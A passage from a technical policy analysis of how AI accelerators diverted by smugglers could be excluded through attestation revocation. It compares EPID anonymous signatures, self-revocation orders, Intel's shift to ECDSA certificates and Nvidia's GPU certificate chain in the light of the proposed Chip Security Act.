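In the scheme designed by Scopelliti and colleagues, the infrastructure sends trusted timestamps to a secure component in each vehicle, along with orders to revoke particular pseudonyms. The component deletes its credentials if one of the pseudonyms is its own. Blocking these messages also cuts off the timestamps, so other vehicles can reject the outdated signatures. The designers formally verified that revocation takes effect within a fixed time even if an attacker drops or delays messages. Vehicles don't have to identify themselves to stay valid, but the method depends on the secure component carrying out the order. It could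 therefore work against a diverted chip, but not against a thief who has copied the key to another machine.

### The issuer's power over its customers

An issuer that controls renewal can exclude any customer by not renewing the credentials of that customer's chips. It doesn't need a bad signature as evidence, and the refusal need not appear on any public list. Intel's reasons for revoking an EPID group already include a subscriber ending or violating a service agreement. A chipmaker could use the same power in a commercial dispute, and its government could order it to stop renewing credentials for chips in a particular country. Those chips would lose access only to services that require a valid report, unless they also needed a current licence to compute at all.

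The issuer could give every customer it refuses a signed statement of the reason, which the customer could publish or take to court. Customers would also depend less on one company if several issuers could renew credentials. For EPID, Intel's own key facility was the only issuer available.

If any one of three issuers can renew a chip's credential, customers are well protected against outages and unfair refusals, but a smuggler needs only one lenient issuer. If all three must agree, each can cut off any customer. If two of the three had to agree, renewal could continue during one issuer's outage, and no single issuer could cut off a chip or keep one renewed, though two governments acting together could still do either.

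## Excluding a diverted chip whose key is intact

Brickell and Li saw no reason to revoke an EPID device that someone had stolen or resold, because it is still "a valid platform". This makes sense for the uses they had in mind. A film studio's server needs to check that a device will protect a decryption key, and a second-hand device does that as well as a new one. This reasoning doesn't hold for export control, which restricts where a chip may be and who may use it.

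The private-key revocation list can't exclude a diverted chip whose key is intact. But the chip still behaves as its manufacturer designed it, so a regulator can send it commands that a thief with a copied key would ignore.

### How many chips are missing

Smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, according to an estimate cited in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an interview published by Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Those chips have as much computing power as one or two of the leading AI supercomputers had in early 2026.

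Nobody has counted these chips, but indictments and investigative journalism have revealed more than ten smuggling schemes, which together set a minimum. Researchers at Epoch AI and at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, have estimated the total with statistical models based on those cases. Jacob Feldgoise, the CSET researcher whom Tavenner interviewed, explains that the result depends heavily on how much smuggling has gone undetected. For example, 100,000 chips in known schemes would imply a total of 200,000 if half of all smuggled chips went undetected, or a million if 90% did.

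Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that he believes smugglers are moving computers with Nvidia chips (*Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, Mollman, 2026). He gave no number, according to *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026).

Some chips reach a forbidden user without leaving the countries where they are allowed. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, lists purchases by universities and transshipment through Southeast Asia among the routes still in use. McGuire describes Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that US authorities are investigating. Suppliers could ship it billions of dollars' worth of AI chips without a licence because it was formally a Singaporean company. Investigators have not yet established whether it was a Chinese shell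 company. If it was, its chips could have passed every location check while in a Southeast Asian data centre.

### The Chip Security Act

US lawmakers have proposed making exporters check where their chips are. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced its version on 26 March 2026. That version would require the Department of Commerce to establish "chip security mechanisms" for advanced chips sold abroad, according to *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). In July, *Tech* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) reported that senators planned to add the Act and two other export-control measures to the annual defence bill. Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott signalled support for the chip measures on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).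 The Act was not yet law on 5 December, but McGuire expected Congress to pass all three measures by the end of the year.

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the main provisions of the committee's version of the act. Within a year of enactment, every covered chip sent abroad would need a mechanism that can reliably verify whether someone has diverted it. The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure such as periodic on-site audits. Commerce could later require stronger mechanisms, but possibly not until about four years after enactment.

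The original version of the Act also required exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. The committee's version requires a report whenever the mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not gone to a forbidden destination, after a reasonable time to verify or repair the mechanism. An exporter would therefore have to report a chip that merely stops responding.

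These provisions cover detection and reporting but don't require anyone to revoke or disable a chip. A duty to report each unconfirmed chip is still hard to meet with anonymous signatures alone, because nobody knows which chip failed to sign.

### Serial numbers and silent chips

Suppose investigators seize a smuggler's invoices and find the serial numbers of 800 accelerators. The verifier has millions of valid reports, but none includes a serial number or anything derived from one, so the investigators can't tell whether any of the 800 chips has reported since it was smuggled, or from where.

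The verifier would not have noticed the loss either. Identifying certificates would show which chip had stopped reporting, but with anonymous signatures on random bases, another chip can report twice to make up for the missing one. A named base that changes every day would at least let the verifier count the chips that report. If a company has 10,000 accelerators and the verifier receives 9,700 different values of K, then 300 chips did not report. They could be in China, broken, switched off or waiting for repair. If 3% of the company's chips are out of service on a normal day, the count would be the same on a day when a smuggler had 300 chips and the company kept all the others running.

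A count also doesn't show which chips to exclude. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026) recommends that a single entity know each chip's intended location and check it, even if the chip changes hands several times. Anonymous attestation can show that some genuine chip is in Malaysia, but not that it is the chip whose licence names Malaysia. A company could still use anonymous reports for everyday attestation and meet the Act's requirements through on-site audits in which inspectors read the serial numbers.

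### Records made before the sale

The simplest way to connect a chip's serial number with its anonymous key is to record both at enrolment. The record can contain a revocation token, which also lets anyone holding the token trace the chip in secret, or the chip's prime in an accumulator, which lets the issuer remove the chip but not trace it. Either way, the manufacturer has to make the record before it sells the chip, when nobody knows which chips smugglers will take.

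The record must also link the number on an invoice to the right chip. According to Tavenner's interview, a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user. The invoice may list only the server, which often contains eight accelerators. If a technician later replaces one and nobody updates the record, revoking the server's eight original chips will miss the new one and may exclude a repaired chip that now belongs to somebody else.

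A manufacturer that kept no record can't create one later for chips it no longer controls, because smugglers won't bring theirs in. It can instead ask all owners to register their chips and re-key the group, giving new credentials only to registered chips. This excludes smuggled chips without the need to identify them, unless smugglers register them through a front company. It also excludes honest owners who missed the announcement.

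Renewal requires less foresight about diversion, because the issuer can refuse a chip by its serial number each time its credential is due for renewal. If credentials last a week, for example, the issuer also gets a weekly list of the serial numbers of chips that did not renew. Those chips lose their credentials automatically, even if nobody suspects smuggling, and an exporter could use the list to fulfil the Act's reporting duty.

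The list of chips that missed a renewal will include many that nobody diverted. New accelerators in a distributor's warehouse have no power and can't renew, so the issuer would have to start expecting renewals only after installation. A smuggler could exploit this by stealing chips before their first use. The issuer should therefore give new chips no credential until somebody installs them at an approved site.

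### A signature from the wrong place

If there is no usable record, the regulator can still block a diverted chip by putting the tag from one of the chip's signatures on the signature revocation list. The obvious source of such a signature is a location check, but these checks rarely prove that a chip is in a forbidden country. A fast reply proves that the chip is near the landmark server, but a slow one doesn't prove that it is far away, because a 60-millisecond reply could come from 6,000 kilometres away or, on a congested line, from the next building.

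To show that a chip is inside a forbidden country, the regulator would need the chip to reply quickly to a landmark in that country or near its border. Even then, the border can fall within the margin of error. CSET puts the accuracy of location verification at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026).

Investigators could get better evidence by renting a machine in a suspect data centre and requesting an attestation report, as a cautious customer might. If the data centre had 1,000 diverted chips and assigned one at random to each request, investigators would need about 7,500 requests on average to reach every chip. If they collected all the signatures before revoking any chips, they couldn't tell which came from the same chip and would have to put all 7,500 tags on the revocation list.

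The investigators can avoid this by adding each tag to the list before making the next request. A chip whose tag is listed can no longer produce a valid report, so every new valid report must come from another chip. They still need about 7,500 requests, but they list only 1,000 tags. But the operator will notice the refusals long before the investigators finish and can stop offering attestation to new customers.

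If a smuggler never lets the chips sign, investigators have nothing to put on a revocation list. But the chips then can't use any service that requires a report, and revocation could only have blocked that access.

### Revoking a whole shipment

If the manufacturer gives every shipment its own group, the regulator can exclude diverted chips without their serial numbers or signatures. It only needs to know which shipment was diverted, and then revokes that group's public key. This works well if a front company bought the whole shipment, because the group then has no honest owners.

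If smugglers took only part of the shipment, revoking the group also excludes the chips they didn't take. For example, if 500 chips disappear from a group of 10,000, the owners of the other 9,500 must enrol in a new group. To keep the smuggled chips out, the issuer has to ask each chip for its identity or inspect it, so honest owners lose time and some privacy. With smaller groups, each revocation would exclude fewer legitimate chips, but the chips would also have less anonymity.

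Trade rules that cover whole countries cause similar harm. In November 2026 the Commerce Department began requiring licences for AI chip exports to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries. Richard Rudometkin, who sells servers in Malaysia, supports additional safeguards. But he complained that honest customers who had already passed background checks now face "an entirely new layer of compliance" (Martin 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

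### Ordering the chip to stop signing

An intact device can also exclude itself. In the vehicle scheme by Scopelliti and colleagues, a secure component deletes its own credentials when the authority orders it to. *REWIRE* (2015), by Förster, Löhr and colleagues, had already proposed such self-revocation. The authority broadcasts the pseudonym that a misbehaving vehicle used and never learns which vehicle obeyed. *Direct Anonymous Attestation on the Road* (2021), by Larsen, Giannetsos and colleagues, developed the idea for DAA and tested it on a trusted platform module.

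An AI chip could follow the same kind of order. If the order contains a tag, the chip tests the tag against its own secret, as EPID chips already do before they sign. But if the verifier trusts the chip to obey, the chip can leave out the non-revocation proof. At the speeds assumed earlier, checking 450,000 tags takes 45 seconds on a fast core or 75 minutes on a small security module. The chip needs to check each tag only once, and its reports don't get any longer.

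For a diverted chip, the order could contain the serial number. The chip stores its own number and can compare it with the list almost instantly. Nobody needs a record connecting serial numbers with anonymous keys, because the chip holds both. Investigators could therefore act on an invoice without any authority gaining the power to trace reports.

The smuggler will try to keep the order from reaching the chip. To prevent this, the authority numbers each version of the list, and the chip includes the number of the latest version it has processed in every signed report. The exchange would go as follows:

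1. The authority adds the serial number to the list, signs the new version and publishes it.
2. A verifier asks for a report and accepts only the latest version number.
3. A chip with an older version must download and process the new one before it can pass.
4. If the chip finds its own serial number, it records that it is revoked and refuses to sign.

Blocking the order therefore has the same effect as delivering it. The chip must keep the version number and the record of its revocation in memory that the owner can't reset, or the smuggler could restore an earlier state. As with signature lists and accumulators, chips should also check that everyone has received the same list, so that the authority can't identify a machine by sending it a special version.

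All of this depends on the key being safe. A thief who has extracted f can sign with a program on an ordinary computer. The program ignores the order and writes the latest version number into its reports, and the verifier can't tell them from reports by a chip that follows the order. Even with a safe key, the chip will go on signing if the owner can make it skip the comparison by interfering with its power supply at the right moment.

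A regulator could combine self-revocation for diverted chips with EPID's proofs for stolen keys. The long list of smuggled chips would then place almost no burden on honest owners, and only the shorter list of tags from stolen keys would require proofs. The regulator would still have to limit how often each key can sign, or a smuggler could use one key extracted from a lawful chip to sign for all the diverted ones.

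### What a revoked chip can still do

Revocation doesn't stop a chip from computing, so it may not affect a company that trains its own model on smuggled chips in its own building. Such a company may never need to prove anything to an outside verifier.

Exclusion has more effect if the owner wants something that others can withhold. A cloud provider's customers may refuse to upload confidential data without a valid attestation report. An AI developer could release its model's weights only to machines that pass attestation. Nvidia can also withhold cooperation. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that cloud providers must join Nvidia's monitoring programme to qualify for official partner status.

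Such pressure works best on companies that want to keep buying openly. Rudometkin told Martin that his company would adopt Nvidia's tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence, if that helped his customers get approval for chips. By contrast, Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on its internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but Megaspeed kept receiving AI chips from other Nvidia customers, according to McGuire.

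Refusing software updates has limited effect, because the old drivers still work and a smuggler can copy new ones from an honest owner. The manufacturer could prevent simple copying by encrypting each update for a particular chip and sending it only after a valid report. Even then, a chip without updates loses performance and compatibility gradually, and most of its useful life may have passed before the loss matters.

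*Secure, Governable Chips*, a 2024 CNAS report by Aarne, Fist and Withers, proposes operating licences that a chip would have to renew periodically to keep working properly. The manufacturer or a regulator would refuse to renew the licence of a chip it knows was smuggled. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* similarly expects that regulators could lock or throttle chips in restricted places once chips have the necessary mechanisms.

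A smuggler needs a signing key to deceive a verifier, but using an unlicensed chip means defeating the part of the chip that checks licences. The smuggler has unlimited physical access to the chip while attempting this. If all of the chip's computing power depends on one checking circuit, one successful attack on that circuit unlocks all of that power.

Petrie addresses this weakness in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) by spreading thousands of independent security blocks through the accelerator. Each block generates a random number and accepts only a licence with a valid signature for that number, so the owner can't reuse an old licence. An attacker would have to disable many blocks inside the silicon instead of bypassing one. The design uses standard circuit components, but manufacturers would have to build them into new chips, so it can't disable the 450,000 accelerators that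 smugglers may already have taken to China.

Licences could also preserve anonymity. The chip would sign its random number anonymously, and the issuer would return a licence for that number without learning which chip signed it. To stop a smuggler from using one extracted key to get licences for many diverted chips, the issuer could require a named base and grant each key only one licence per period.

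Off-switches make mistakes more expensive. An honest owner who loses access to updates for a week loses little, but if 10,000 accelerators that each earn $3 an hour stop for a week, their owner loses about $5 million. An authority that can stop chips therefore needs better evidence than one that can only refuse services. An outage at the licensing server could also do as much harm as a wrong decision.

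### Lawful resale and false alarms

A chip in an unexpected place may have a lawful new owner. Suppose a Japanese company sells 200 used accelerators to a Brazilian university with the necessary licence. If the register still lists them in Japan, all 200 will look diverted. CNAS (2025) proposes that companies report exports, re-exports and changes of ownership to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls. The committee's version of the Chip Security Act would let Commerce keep a record of every exported chip's location and end user, though Rehman notes that the record is optional.

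An anonymous scheme could include the permitted country in the chip's credential. The chip would prove that its credential covers the place where the check found it, without revealing which chip it is. After a lawful resale, the issuer would replace the credential with one for the new country. Owners couldn't resell chips for use in another country without the issuer's cooperation, so the issuer would need a deadline for handling requests.

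A chip's location alone can't always show whether it was exported lawfully. Two identical accelerators may sit in the same Malaysian rack, one shipped before the licence requirement of November 2026 and the other afterwards without a licence. Their location reports would look the same, and only the export date would distinguish them.

Some lawful chips will also fail location checks because of slow networks, faulty equipment or maintenance. Suppose the regulator checks five million lawful chips every week and one in 10,000 still fails after several attempts, producing 500 false alarms a week. If the checks also catch 50 smuggled chips a week, ten out of every eleven alarms concern honest owners, and automatic revocation would be a serious mistake.

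CSET therefore treats failed location checks as leads for physical inspections. Feldgoise told Tavenner that CSET researchers simulated more than ten million scenarios, and that inspections alone never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed location checks. Inspecting only the flagged chips is much cheaper than inspecting all of them, but inspectors need an address or owner to visit, and an anonymous report may not include one.

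### Appeals and reinstatement

An owner can contest a revocation only after learning about it. If the regulator excludes the chip by serial number, it can notify the registered owner, explain the reason and set a date for the exclusion. If it lists an anonymous signature instead, it doesn't know whom to notify, and the owner finds out only when the chip stops passing attestation.

The owner of a chip excluded by serial number can invite an inspector, who should have the chip confirm its number cryptographically in case smugglers have copied that number onto false papers. If the exclusion rests on a finding about the chip's location, the regulator should have to produce the signed report and the landmark's timing records. CSET recommends that a certified third party run the landmark and reporting servers to avoid conflicts of interest. This would also give an appeal body records that neither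 side controls.

Letting the chip keep its access during an appeal would give smugglers a reason to appeal just to gain time, but cutting it off would make an honest owner bear the loss until the decision. The regulator could suspend the chip's access to new services at once but wait for an inspection before stopping its computation. Nvidia can already suspend an identifying certificate by placing it on hold.

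How easily the regulator can correct a mistake depends on how it excluded the chip:

| Method of exclusion | What reinstatement requires | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent revocation token | Enrolment with a new secret | Verifiers can still link the chip's old reports |
| Token for each period | No further tokens for that chip | Reports from periods with a published token stay linkable |
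| Removal from an accumulator | A new witness from the issuer | The removal stays in the public record |
| Refusal to renew | A new credential | The issuer's own record of the refusal |
| Listed signature | Deletion of the tag from every verifier's list | Other tags from the same chip may still block it |
| Revoked group | Enrolment of each honest chip in another group | Reports show membership of the new group |
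| Order to stop signing | A signed order to resume, or a new enrolment | The chip's record of both orders |

After the regulator deletes a tag, the owner can have the chip test the remaining tags against its secret. If another tag matches, the owner has to contest that one too.

A self-revoking chip can be designed either to lock its key or to erase it. A locked chip can resume after a signed order from the authority. Each order needs a number that the chip accepts only once, or a smuggler could save an old order and use it to undo a later revocation. If the chip erases its key, as vehicles do in *REWIRE*, there is no key left to unlock, so a wrongly excluded chip would have to enrol again. It can do so only if it still has a separate identity key to show the issuer that it is genuine.

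## Intel's move from anonymous to identifying attestation

Intel ran an anonymous attestation service for its SGX processors until April 2025. Its newer server processors attest with ordinary signatures, and each server has a certificate that identifies it. The new system makes it much easier to revoke a machine, and customers can check attestation reports without Intel's help. In explaining the change, Intel mainly discusses this independence and doesn't mention the difficulty of revocation.

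### The EPID attestation service

While designing SGX, Intel noticed a lack of services for general-purpose attestation with trusted platform modules, according to its *An update on 3rd Party Attestation* (2018). Intel therefore offered a free attestation service for SGX and chose EPID to protect users' privacy.

*OPERA* (Chen, Zhang and Lai, 2019) describes how a processor joined an EPID group. The processor sent Intel its Platform Provisioning ID (PPID), a permanent number unique to that machine, along with the security version of its hardware and software. Intel put all processors of the same type and version into one group, so each group contained millions of machines. The processor then enrolled in its group.

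Attestation took five steps:

1. A program in an enclave, SGX's protected area of memory, requested a "quote", Intel's term for an attestation report.
2. The quoting enclave, an Intel program on the same processor, wrote the quote. It contained a fingerprint of the program, the identity of the program's developer and 64 bytes that the program could choose. The quoting enclave signed the quote with the EPID key and encrypted it so that only Intel could read it.
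3. The customer, usually the developer of the program, received the quote and forwarded it to Intel's attestation service.
4. Intel decrypted the quote, checked the signature and the revocation lists, and sent back a signed result.
5. If the result was good, the customer sent the enclave its secrets, such as decryption keys.

Besides valid or revoked, the service could report that a machine's group was out of date. According to documentation quoted by Elephant, a user of Intel's support forum, this result meant that Intel had not identified the machine as compromised, and the customer had to decide whether to trust it. The service also handled quotes with linkable signatures, according to Intel. Like DAA's named base, these let a customer recognise a returning machine, because the service reported the same pseudonym for every quote signed with one EPID key.

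Customers could not check quotes themselves, because only Intel could decrypt them. Yi, another forum user, asked whether a company could run its own EPID server and manage its own revocation list. Intel's staff replied that only Intel's service could generate the signature revocation list. They recommended that customers who wanted to run their own service use a new system that did not rely on EPID.

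Intel could not tell which machine had made a quote, but according to Chen and colleagues it did learn the customer's identity, the program, the program's developer, the 64 bytes of data and possibly the customer's internet address. They also objected that every check had to go through a single service over the internet, which was too slow for cloud programs that start and stop frequently, or for blockchains in which thousands of machines check one another.

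### How Intel retired EPID

In December 2018 Intel presented Data Center Attestation Primitives (DCAP), software that customers could use to build their own attestation services. It uses the Elliptic Curve Digital Signature Algorithm (ECDSA), an ordinary signature scheme in which each key pair belongs to one signer. The first servers it supported had Xeon E processors. According to Intel, the E-2200 and E-2300 series supported both EPID and ECDSA, so their owners could choose either.

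Owners of larger servers soon lost that choice. The third generation of Xeon Scalable, Intel's main line of server processors, supports only ECDSA, and Intel said the same would apply to all later generations. Consumer processors with SGX still supported EPID. Intel's support staff told a developer that the existing attestation service could not check quotes from the new server processors, and that the service provider would have to build its own service with DCAP.

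Intel's *End of Life Announcement* gave notice that the EPID service would close. Intel limited access to the developer version from 29 September 2024 and shut down the whole service on 2 April 2025. No other company could take over checking EPID quotes, because the quoting enclave encrypted them for Intel's server.

Intel (2026) then removed EPID attestation from its SGX development kit for Linux in version 2.28, dated 5 March 2026. The kit no longer includes the functions for requesting an EPID quote, so developers have to change older programs that use them before building with the new version. The functions for ECDSA quotes remain.

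### A certificate for every machine

An ECDSA quote depends on a chain of keys. It begins with a root provisioning key, which is different in every processor. Intel also knows this key, as Sharemind explains, so both can derive further keys from it:

1. The processor combines the root key with its current security version to derive a provisioning certification key.
2. Intel derives the public half of the same key and issues a certificate for it.
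3. The quoting enclave generates a separate key pair, the attestation key. Another Intel enclave signs the public half with the provisioning certification key, and this signature serves as the attestation key's certificate.
4. The quoting enclave signs quotes with the attestation key.
5. The verifier follows the signatures back from the quote to the attestation key, the machine's certificate, an intermediate Intel authority and finally Intel's root certificate.
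6. The verifier checks Intel's revocation lists and compares the machine's security version with a list of versions that Intel publishes.

Servers with several processors must register before Intel can issue their certificates. Intel checks that the server is genuine and not revoked, then stores the root keys that its processors share. Intel also describes an alternative policy, under which it discards these keys as soon as it has derived the provisioning certification key but still keeps standard information about the machine.

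Intel (2020) specifies that each machine's certificate includes the PPID, a code for the processor model, and the security versions of 16 components. The certificate is valid for about seven years.

The same specification sets out three revocation lists:

| Issuer of the list | What the list can revoke |
|---|---|
| Root authority | Intel's intermediate authorities and the key that signs the published security versions |
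| Processor authority | Certificates of machines with one processor |
| Platform authority | Certificates of machines with several processors |

### Revoking one machine

To revoke a machine, Intel adds the serial number of the machine's certificate to the appropriate revocation list. A verifier with the new list then rejects the machine's quotes. Other machines do no extra work, and the verifier only has to look up a number, whereas EPID requires every chip to add a proof for each entry on the signature revocation list.

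One machine can have several certificates, however, each with its own serial number, because its provisioning certification key changes with its security version. To exclude the machine completely, Intel has to revoke all of them and refuse to issue more. Intel can find these certificates through the machine's PPID, which stays the same after an update.

A verifier can also keep a private list of PPIDs. If a bank catches a server misbehaving, it can block that server immediately without asking Intel, and the block will still work after the next security update. EPID customers could do something similar only with linkable quotes, by refusing the machine's pseudonym, and that block lasted only until the machine got a new EPID key after a security update.

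This method works for both compromised and diverted machines. If a thief signs quotes with an extracted attestation key, every forged quote needs the certificate of the machine the key came from. If the key is intact but someone has smuggled the machine, a single quote identifies it. An invoice is enough to identify the machine only if someone has recorded which PPID belongs to the serial number on the invoice.

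Intel's revocation lists don't cover individual attestation keys. If someone steals one, Intel has to revoke the certificate for the provisioning certification key that certified it, which also invalidates any other attestation keys the machine certified with that key.

Yi worried that a company running its own attestation service might miss a new revocation. This can happen because such a service uses stored copies of the revocation lists. Intel tells data centres to refresh each copy before it expires.

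### Downgrading a whole class

Intel uses the published security versions when a flaw affects a whole class of processors. If a fix raises one component's version from 7 to 8, for example, Intel signs a new list that marks version 8 as up to date and version 7 as out of date. A machine that installs the fix derives a new provisioning certification key and gets a new certificate, which shows version 8. An unpatched machine still has a certificate with version 7, so the verifier can tell that it lacks the fix. Intel can downgrade millions of machines this way with one signed list, without naming any of them.

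Verifiers don't all apply the downgrade at the same time, because Intel makes the new data the default only after 12 months. Until then, one verifier may reject an unpatched machine as out of date while another accepts it as current.

Operators may also need to do more than install a patch before their machines pass under the new list. Some fixes take effect while the server is running, but the operator must shut down all enclaves before the new version can appear in attestation quotes. Other fixes require new firmware and a restart.

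EPID could also separate patched from unpatched machines, by moving the patched ones into a new group. Identifying certificates therefore made little difference to Intel's ability to downgrade a whole class of machines. They mainly made it easier to exclude a single machine.

### What verifiers and Intel can see

The two systems reveal different information to different parties:

| | EPID service | ECDSA attestation |
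|---|---|---|
| What the verifier learns about the machine | Its group, which shows the processor type and security version, and a pseudonym if the quote is linkable | Its permanent identifier |
| What Intel learns from each check | The customer, the program and the attached data, but not the machine | Nothing, if the verifier uses stored data |
| What Intel learns during setup | The machine's permanent identifier | The same identifier, and which account requested the certificate |
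| Who can block a single machine | Intel for all customers, and each customer for itself if it uses linkable quotes | Intel for all verifiers, and each verifier for itself |

With ECDSA, anyone who receives several quotes and their certificates can tell which came from the same machine. Replacing the attestation key doesn't prevent this, because the same machine has to certify the new key. Two verifiers can also link a machine's quotes by matching their records. Even after a security update changes the provisioning certification key, the new certificate contains the same PPID.

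Chen and colleagues describe one way to misuse this information in a public cloud. An attacker rents virtual machines until one has the same certificate as the victim's service. The attacker then knows that both run on the same hardware and can try to spy on the victim through it.

A cloud provider can prevent this by keeping the certificates to itself and checking quotes for its customers, but the customers then have to trust its answer. Chen and colleagues point out that a provider who runs both the machines and the attestation service could run the programs on hardware without SGX and still report that they had passed.

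However, customers gained privacy from Intel. A data centre can download the certificates and lists when it installs its servers, store them locally and check quotes offline, so Intel doesn't learn when a customer checks a quote or which program the quote concerns.

What Intel can still see depends on the setup. A data centre must use a registered access key to request its machines' certificates, so Intel can tell which account requested certificates for which machine. If the data centre downloads certificates only as it needs them, Intel can also see when it needs them. Customers who don't want to run their own service can use Intel Trust Authority, which checks quotes for them, making Intel the verifier again.

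### Why Intel made the change

In 2018 Intel wrote that large enterprises and service providers had consistently asked to build their own attestation systems. Intel's *Orientation Guide*, a product brief from 2019, lists four limitations that the new system was meant to address:

- Some organisations run large parts of their networks where machines can't reach internet services.
- Some don't want to leave decisions about trust to an outside company.
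- Peer-to-peer systems work better without a single point of verification.
- Some environments have "requirements that conflict with the privacy properties" of EPID.

Intel later gave a more direct reason for removing EPID from its larger server processors. It said data-centre customers and the companies around them had moved to ECDSA mainly because it gave them more control and made them less dependent on Intel's infrastructure.

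Intel said it closed the EPID service because many of the processors that used it had passed the end of their support period and newer ones worked only with ECDSA. The second reason is a result of Intel's own earlier decision, so it doesn't explain why Intel stopped putting EPID into new processors.

None of these documents mentions the cost of revocation or says that customers had little interest in anonymity. The closest they come is the statement about conflicting requirements. Intel's *Strengthen Enclave Trust with Attestation* makes that point more bluntly, listing the need to "prevent platform anonymity where it is not permitted" among the reasons to use ECDSA. Some customers evidently had to identify their machines, but Intel doesn't say who they were or what rules they had to follow.

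The move away from EPID also doesn't show how much customers valued anonymity, because their choice of signature also determined who could check quotes. EPID gave them anonymity but required Intel to check every quote, while ECDSA let them check quotes themselves but made their machines identifiable. A company that valued anonymity might still have chosen ECDSA because it wanted to work offline.

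### Combining anonymity with independence

Chen and colleagues built a prototype, OPERA, to show that customers could have had both anonymous quotes and a way to verify them without sending them to Intel. Anyone can run an OPERA issuing enclave, which creates its own EPID group. A second enclave on each customer's machine joins that group and signs quotes anonymously, and verifiers check the quotes themselves. The code of both enclaves is public, so anyone can inspect what information they collect.

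The prototype still used Intel's EPID service to confirm, for example once a day, that the enclaves were running on genuine and up-to-date processors. But Intel saw only these checks, not the customers' programs.

Chen and colleagues also outlined a DCAP-based version that wouldn't need the EPID service. When a machine enrolled, the issuing enclave would check its identifying certificate and then give the machine an anonymous key, without recording the certificate or passing it on. Verifiers would see the identity of the server that runs the issuing enclave, but not that of the machine that made the quote.

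An AI chip with an identifying certificate could enrol in much the same way. The issuing enclave could refuse chips whose certificates were on a revocation list, and require the others to renew their anonymous keys regularly. This would combine simple revocation by serial number with anonymous reports, so manufacturers wouldn't have to build EPID into the chips.

The weakness of this design is the issuing enclave. Chen and colleagues assume that enclaves on up-to-date processors are secure, but researchers have repeatedly extracted keys from SGX. An attacker who obtained the issuing key could create anonymous keys for chips that don't exist. A regulator would need to keep chip owners from controlling the issuing server, and the owners would want to confirm that it was running the published code.

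### Customers and foreign governments as verifiers

Data-centre operators have accepted machines that identify themselves, though owners of recent Xeon Scalable processors had no anonymous alternative. Their acceptance suggests that identifying attestation is workable for AI data centres, many of which already have accelerators with identifying certificates. It is weaker evidence that operators would accept a foreign regulator as the verifier.

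In Intel's system, the verifier is usually either the data centre's operator or one of its customers. A customer sees the certificates of the machines it rents and has a contract with their owner. If the operator checks its own machines, the identifiers need not leave the company.

A regulator, by contrast, would receive reports from every covered accelerator and could compile the inventory that owners hope to avoid. It would also have legal powers over the manufacturer and possibly over the owner. Companies that readily show a certificate to a paying customer might object to giving a foreign government this information.

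Operators also couldn't protect their privacy by checking the chips themselves and giving the regulator only the results. Under export controls, the operator may have diverted the chips itself, and it could report that missing chips had passed. The regulator would have to check the signed reports itself or use an independent verifier. The verifier could hide the chips' identities from the regulator unless a check failed, but owners would have to trust it to keep the records secret.

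Foreign owners might also object that Intel knows each processor's root provisioning key. With it, Intel could in principle derive the private half of the provisioning certification key and sign quotes in that machine's name. Under EPID, a dishonest issuer could invent new members but could not sign with an existing member's secret. An AI chip could instead generate its own key pair and give the manufacturer only the public half. The manufacturer could still certify a false key, but it would not have the chip's private key.

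## How Nvidia revokes AI accelerators today

Each Nvidia data-centre GPU identifies itself when it attests, and Nvidia can revoke individual GPUs through an online service. Nvidia's *Releases* dates the service to July 2023, when it covered only the H100. Nvidia built the system for confidential computing rather than export control. In confidential computing, a customer wants evidence that a rented machine will hide data from its operator.

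### Five certificates for each GPU

During manufacture, Nvidia burns a private identity key into fuses on each H100. According to Nvidia's white paper *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023), the company keeps the public key and destroys all other copies of the private key. Owners have to trust that Nvidia has destroyed them.

The GPU doesn't sign reports with this identity key. At each full reset it derives an attestation key, and it uses the identity key to sign a certificate for it. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), an independent security analysis, describes the chain of five certificates that leads from there to Nvidia. Their positions in the chain determine what each revocation would exclude:

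| Certificate | Where the verifier gets it | What its revocation would exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation | GPU | The chip's current attestation key |
| Device identity | GPU | One chip |
| Provisioner | Driver | Every chip whose identity it certifies |
| Model | Driver | Every chip of that model |
| Root | Driver | Every chip under that root |

The chip issues its own attestation certificate, so if a thief extracted an attestation key, Nvidia would presumably revoke the device identity certificate above it in the chain.

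These certificates are not meant to expire. Intel (2026) shows a sample result for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips with an expiry date of 31 December 9999. Nvidia therefore can't exclude a chip by letting its certificate expire, and must keep each revocation on record for as long as anyone might accept the chip.

### One check from start to finish

A check proceeds roughly as follows:

1. The verifier sends the GPU a nonce, a random number that it uses only once.
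2. The GPU signs a report with its attestation key. The report contains the nonce and measurements of the GPU's firmware and settings.
3. The verifier obtains the report and the five certificates, and follows the signatures up to Nvidia's root.
4. It asks Nvidia's status service whether any of the certificates is revoked. The service uses the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), and the verifier identifies each certificate by its serial number.
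5. It checks the signature on the report and the nonce, which shows that the report is new.
6. It downloads Nvidia's reference values for the GPU's driver and firmware versions, and compares them with the measurements.
7. It applies its own policy and accepts or rejects the GPU.

The customer can run most of these steps on its own machine or send the report to Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service, which returns a signed result.

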